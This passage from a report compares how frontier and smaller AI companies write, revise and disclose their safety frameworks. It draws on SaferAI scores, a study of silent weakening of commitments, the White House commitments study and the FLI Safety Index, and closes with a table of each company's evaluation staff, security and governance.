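On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text comes from outside the five companies that SaferAI treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). SaferAI suggests that the leaders may have something to learn from the others, or that companies with weaker models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Each explanation probably holds for some companies. Amazon has the best text on security, scoring 74%, and it runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it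 plausibly does much of what it describes. Naver's testing timetable, which scores 90%, looks more like a promise that was easy to make.

The study can't show which promises are real, because SaferAI checked only whether each commitment was present in a company's document. A company that promised an audit and then hired an incompetent auditor would lose no marks. A company with strong safeguards would score too low if its document contained few commitments.

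### Changes that companies leave out of their announcements

Zhu measured how the texts change over time. This is still a study of documents, but it also covers how openly companies disclose their revisions, which is one kind of conduct.

Zhu traced each commitment from one version of a framework to the next and recorded every material change. A change is material if it affects what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post.

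The changelog for OpenAI's April 2025 revision announced the new clause on competitors' safeguards but did not mention a new footnote. Under that footnote, a model adapted from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Zhu therefore counts the footnote as a silent change. A change is partly announced if the company names the subject but leaves out how the commitment changed.

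The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partly announced ones, then:

Strict rate = (S + P) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Zhu examined 392 material changes across eight framework revisions by six companies. The companies announced 140 of these changes, partly announced 134 and did not announce 118. The rate of unannounced changes is 64% on the strict measure, which includes partly announced changes, and 30% on the lenient measure, which excludes them.

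These averages leave out xAI, which has no silent revision rate because it published no account of its revisions. If its 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. The averages also leave out five Anthropic revisions that came with marked-up comparisons. Including them would lower the rates.

Zhu found that 75% of changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, but this figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. Companies have therefore been adding new commitments while weakening many of the old ones.

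Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the gap almost disappeared, at 33% and 30%. Companies usually mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment, but they left out that it had become weaker more often than they left out that a commitment had become stronger. Zhu notes that this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory of decoupling but doesn't infer that anyone meant to mislead.

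The study's main limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also designed the rules and settled disputed cases. All the other coders were Claude models, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Two of these models checked a sample of 50 commitments. Their chance-corrected agreement with Zhu's final codes on whether a company had announced a change was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Their disagreements lowered the strict rate for that sample only from 58% to 52% or 55%, so the result doesn't depend heavily on which model did the coding. It depends more on how finely Zhu divided the text. The strict rate is 49% when counted by section instead of by commitment.

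Human readers have reached similar conclusions about the direction of change. SaferAI found weakened commitments in revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind, and the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Neither finding supports the exact figure of 64%, and nobody has measured how other industries' policies compare.

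A company that copied a leader's framework and follows only the leader's announcements will often not learn that the leader has relaxed a rule the company copied. To find out, it has to compare the leader's old and new texts for itself.

It isn't clear that SB 53 has helped. The strict rate was 60% across the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% across the five completed since, but these are too few revisions to show an effect. The justification that the law requires doesn't have to list each changed commitment, and Zhu proposes making such a list mandatory.

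### What companies disclosed about earlier promises

The best test of whether companies keep voluntary promises uses an older set, the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

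The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. These scores reflect only the practices that companies disclosed. For example, Wang and colleagues found only two companies, Google and the start-up Inflection, that documented a trust and safety team with adequate resources or authority. OpenAI and Anthropic got no credit on that question, although both had staff working on safety. A zero can therefore mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but didn't describe it well enough.

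Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the sixteen scored 0%, including Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the company scores. The other five companies scored at most 67%, so the average can't be higher than 21%.

Secrecy may explain some of these zeros. Some of the sixteen companies also mostly use other developers' models, and Meta was giving away the weights of its main models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed two of the three protections Wang and colleagues looked for, which suggests that others could disclose more. A company can say that few employees can access its weights without describing how it keeps other employees out.

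The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Every member scored higher than every non-member. This may be because members have more staff to do the work, or only because they have more staff to write about it.

Eight companies appear in both this study and SaferAI's, and the two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean an identical order). Companies that disclosed more by the end of 2024 generally had more complete frameworks a year later, and Cohere and NVIDIA were at the bottom of both lists. This is mild evidence that a framework's text reflects something real about the company. But companies score higher in both studies for publishing more, so the agreement could reflect openness rather than safety. The comparison leaves out Magic, Naver and G42, the companies for which the question matters most,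 because they made no commitments to the White House.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index, whose latest edition came out in July 2026, gives companies letter grades for both what they wrote in their safety frameworks and the tests they carried out to assess risk. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance |
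|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Five of the nine companies got a better grade for their framework than for their testing, and only Google DeepMind got a worse one. The differences are small, and reviewers could weigh the evidence as they saw fit, so the grades are only weak evidence that companies are better at writing frameworks than at testing. Z.ai and Alibaba have not published frameworks, but the panel gave them some credit for Chinese regulation, so neither got an F in that category.

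The panel did its own grading, but the index's framework section uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence, so the index isn't a fully independent check on SaferAI's study. The institute also had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful. The index covers none of the smaller companies that published frameworks.

The survey behind the index is more revealing than the grades, because the institute asked companies whether they had implemented their frameworks. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its framework, and Anthropic and Meta answered that they had substantially implemented theirs. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", almost two and a half years after it published its first version. The companies assessed themselves, and OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard. Even so, a small company that adopted a similar framework in 2025 would probably have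 struggled to finish implementing it before OpenAI.

Z.ai's answers show how much a study of frameworks can miss. It told the institute that it had a safety centre with more than ten technical staff, had run a live emergency drill within the past year, kept someone on duty day and night, and could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. If that is true, Z.ai has emergency arrangements that many companies with frameworks haven't described, but SaferAI didn't grade it because it has no framework. The panel still gave Z.ai an F for risk assessment, which matters because an emergency team can't respond to a danger that nobody has tested for. Z.ai's safety centre works on immediate problems such as jailbreaks.

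### Staff, security and governance compared

The table shows what is publicly known about the internal capacity of the main companies discussed so far. "Unknown" means no reliable public figure or description was found, but the company may still have the staff or safeguards in question.

| Company | Evaluation staff | Security | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several teams, number unknown | More than 100 added controls, and 5.2% of staff in security or related roles in May 2025 | A named officer who is also a co-founder, with outside reviews of some risk reports |
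| OpenAI | Several teams, number unknown | Two of three weight protections disclosed by the end of 2024, and tighter isolation of research systems since the 2026 incidents | An advisory group without a veto, and a release delayed over safety concerns |
| xAI | "Only a few" safety staff by a critic's estimate in 2025, current number unknown | Mostly unknown, though Musk said in 2025 that an engineer had taken the code repository | Risk owners not named, and a model released above the company's own limit |
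| G42 | Unknown | Four levels in the framework, level reached unknown | A board of four executives, decisions unknown |
| Naver | A safety centre since March 2026, size unknown | Unknown, with no measures in the 2024 framework | Final decisions with the board or its risk committee under the 2024 framework |
| Magic | Unknown, in a company of 23 people in August 2024 | Unknown, with no head of security in August 2024 | Quarterly reports to the board promised, delivery unknown |
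| Cohere | Unknown | Outside penetration tests, protection of weights unknown | Chief scientist decides on launches |
| Mistral | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, with no published framework |
| Z.ai | More than ten technical safety staff by its own account, number of evaluators unknown | Unknown | No clear structure published |

None of these companies, not even Anthropic or OpenAI, is known to have published how many people evaluate its models for dangerous capabilities. That number would best show whether a company can do the testing it has promised. The closest published figure is Z.ai's, which covers staff whose main work is making products safe.

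Evidence about security is also limited. Anthropic published figures when it introduced stronger safeguards, but most evidence about the other companies comes from their promises or from failures that became public. A company with no known breach may have excellent security, or capable attackers may not have tried to steal anything from it.

The governance column is the fullest because companies can describe their governance without revealing secrets, but most entries describe arrangements rather than decisions. OpenAI's delayed release and xAI's release of a model above its limit are more informative because they show what happened when a safety concern conflicted with a launch. No comparable decision is public for G42, Naver or Magic.

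Less is known about the smaller companies, and the gaps are easy to misread. Researchers, journalists and outside testers have paid more attention to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so more of their failures and safeguards are known. G42's clean record cannot be compared with xAI's poor one until someone has examined G42 as closely. Publishing the number of evaluators at G42 would be a useful start. It would not help attackers, and Z.ai has already disclosed a similar number.
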